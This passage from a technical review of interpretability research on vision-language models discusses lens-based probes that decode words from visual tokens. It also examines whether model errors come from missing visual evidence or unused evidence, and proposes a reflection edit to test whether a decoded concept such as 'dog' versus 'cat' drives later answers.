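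The probe may well produce more false positives among errors than elsewhere. Suppose the right answer is "red", but "green" ranks first at every patch and "red" second. "Red" still beats nine of its ten rivals and scores 0.9, so the probe may accept it even though the visual tokens favour the wrong answer. The error would then count as a failure to use correct visual evidence. Veikherman and colleagues don't appear to report how often the probe also accepts the answer that the model gave. Running it on those answers would show how many errors have evidence for the right colour alone.

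The probe also uses all layers, including the last, which no text position can read. In Qwen, the evidence for colour and for the object rises sharply near the end of the network. In some of Qwen's errors of use, the right word may therefore have become readable too late for the model to use it. Restricting the probe to layers before the text positions have read the image would separate these cases from the rest.

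An intervention supports the distinction between the two kinds of error. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from text to the object's tokens about sevenfold (before renormalising). This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without, so the probe evidently detects something relevant to whether an error can be fixed. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, and increasing attention to a token makes all its content more available, not just the part that decodes as a word.

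### Unreadable evidence counted as missing

The 12% also raises the opposite concern, since more attention to the visual tokens shouldn't help if they lack the answer. Some corrections may be luck, because changing the model's attention can switch it to the right option by chance. Others probably come from evidence that the model could use but the probe couldn't detect.

This mistake is easy to make with open readings, as the stray commas in *When Language Overwrites Vision* and the good captions from LLaMA3 with SigLIP show. Comparing a colour only with other colours avoids much of it.

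For colour and material, the word ranks used by Veikherman and colleagues probably miss little that a simple probe could find. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the full hidden states, and these can use evidence that doesn't lie along any word's direction. In LLaVA, the classifiers reached AUCs of 0.93 for colour, 0.94 for material and 0.83 for shape, no better than the word ranks. They should have done better if much of the evidence were linearly available but not word-like, although having far more parameters to fit may have limited their performance.

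Shape is more doubtful, because one patch is enough to see that a table is wooden but not that it is round. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the evidence for shape may lie outside the object's box. They also say that questions about relations and counting would need a different probe.

When the readouts miss evidence, errors of use look rarer than they are, so missed evidence can't account for the main finding. But it does affect the comparison between models. Qwen's higher share of apparent errors of perception, 30% against 15.6%, may be partly because its visual tokens are harder to decode, rather than because it picks up less visual information.

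### Swapping the decoded word

None of these experiments changes the word at a visual token while leaving the rest of the token alone. The closest test of removal is the one in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. For each object that a caption mentioned, the researchers took the hidden state $t$ of the object's name in text and subtracted it from every visual token with which it had a positive dot product:

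$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the component along $t$. For LLaVA-1.5, $\alpha$ was 3.5 at layer 19, which reverses the component and makes it two and a half times as long. For InstructBLIP, it was 1.5 at layer 1. Across 5,000 COCO images, the edit removed hallucinated objects from the captions in 86.0% of cases for LLaVA-1.5 and 83.3% for InstructBLIP. Objects that were in the picture disappeared from the captions in only 6.9% and 16.2% of cases, respectively.

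The researchers infer that hallucinated objects have a weaker presence in the visual tokens. The result also suggests that captions of real objects don't depend on this one word-like component. In LLaVA-1.5, the edit may have come after the text positions had received some of the image information, but that can't explain the result for InstructBLIP, where the edit came at the first layer. Later layers could still have rebuilt the word from other content. For hallucinated objects, the effect could be specific to the word, or it could come from any strong disturbance to a weakly supported claim. Repeating the edit with random directions of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

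In the experiment closest to a swap, Huang and Wang changed the components of intermediate states that the Jacobian lens associates with a concept. They report that this redirected answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning. The effects were generally stronger when they edited the directions for a set of related words instead of only the concept's name. A decoded concept can therefore affect later reasoning, but a single word seems to capture only part of it.

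Inserting a lens direction is likely to have some effect, because the lens selects directions that influence the output on average. If the insertion changes the answer to "What animal is this?", that is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction. A change in the answer to "What sound does it make?" would be better evidence, because the model has to infer the sound from the inserted concept. The same caution applies to steering Chameleon with English words.

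No published study appears to have swapped the decoded word only at the image positions of an adapter-based model while checking that the other content stayed the same. One way to do it would be to take $d = u_{\text{cat}} - u_{\text{dog}}$, the difference between two unembedding vectors, and reflect each of a dog's visual tokens along it:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d .$$

This edit turns a lead of "dog" over "cat" into an equal lead of "cat" over "dog". It leaves the vector's length and its components at right angles to $d$ unchanged. If the model uses the word, its answers about what the animal is and what sound it makes should change to fit a cat, while its answers about colour and position should stay the same. If it keeps describing a dog, the lens should be applied again at later layers to check whether they have restored the original word.

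In the text-only experiments of *MicroLens*, the logit lens direction was better for changing a position's own output, but the Jacobian lens direction was the one that changed what later positions read. Visual tokens affect the output only through later positions, so a failed swap along $d$ would not be enough to show that the model ignores the concept. One would have to repeat the swap with the Jacobian lens's directions.

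*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which also studies text-only models, includes suitable controls. It swaps one concept for another in paired fill-in-the-blank sentences and compares the full swap with only adding the new concept, only deleting the old one, and random directions of the same size. The full swap brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 15.7 to 59.4% of trials. Deleting the old concept alone rarely promoted the new answer, which suggests that disturbing the state isn't enough to redirect it.

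The reverse edit would be just as useful for images. It would replace the state at the dog's position with that of a cat patch but keep the original component along $d$, so that the lens still ranks "dog" above "cat". If the model then described a cat, its answer would depend on visual content that the decoded word doesn't capture.
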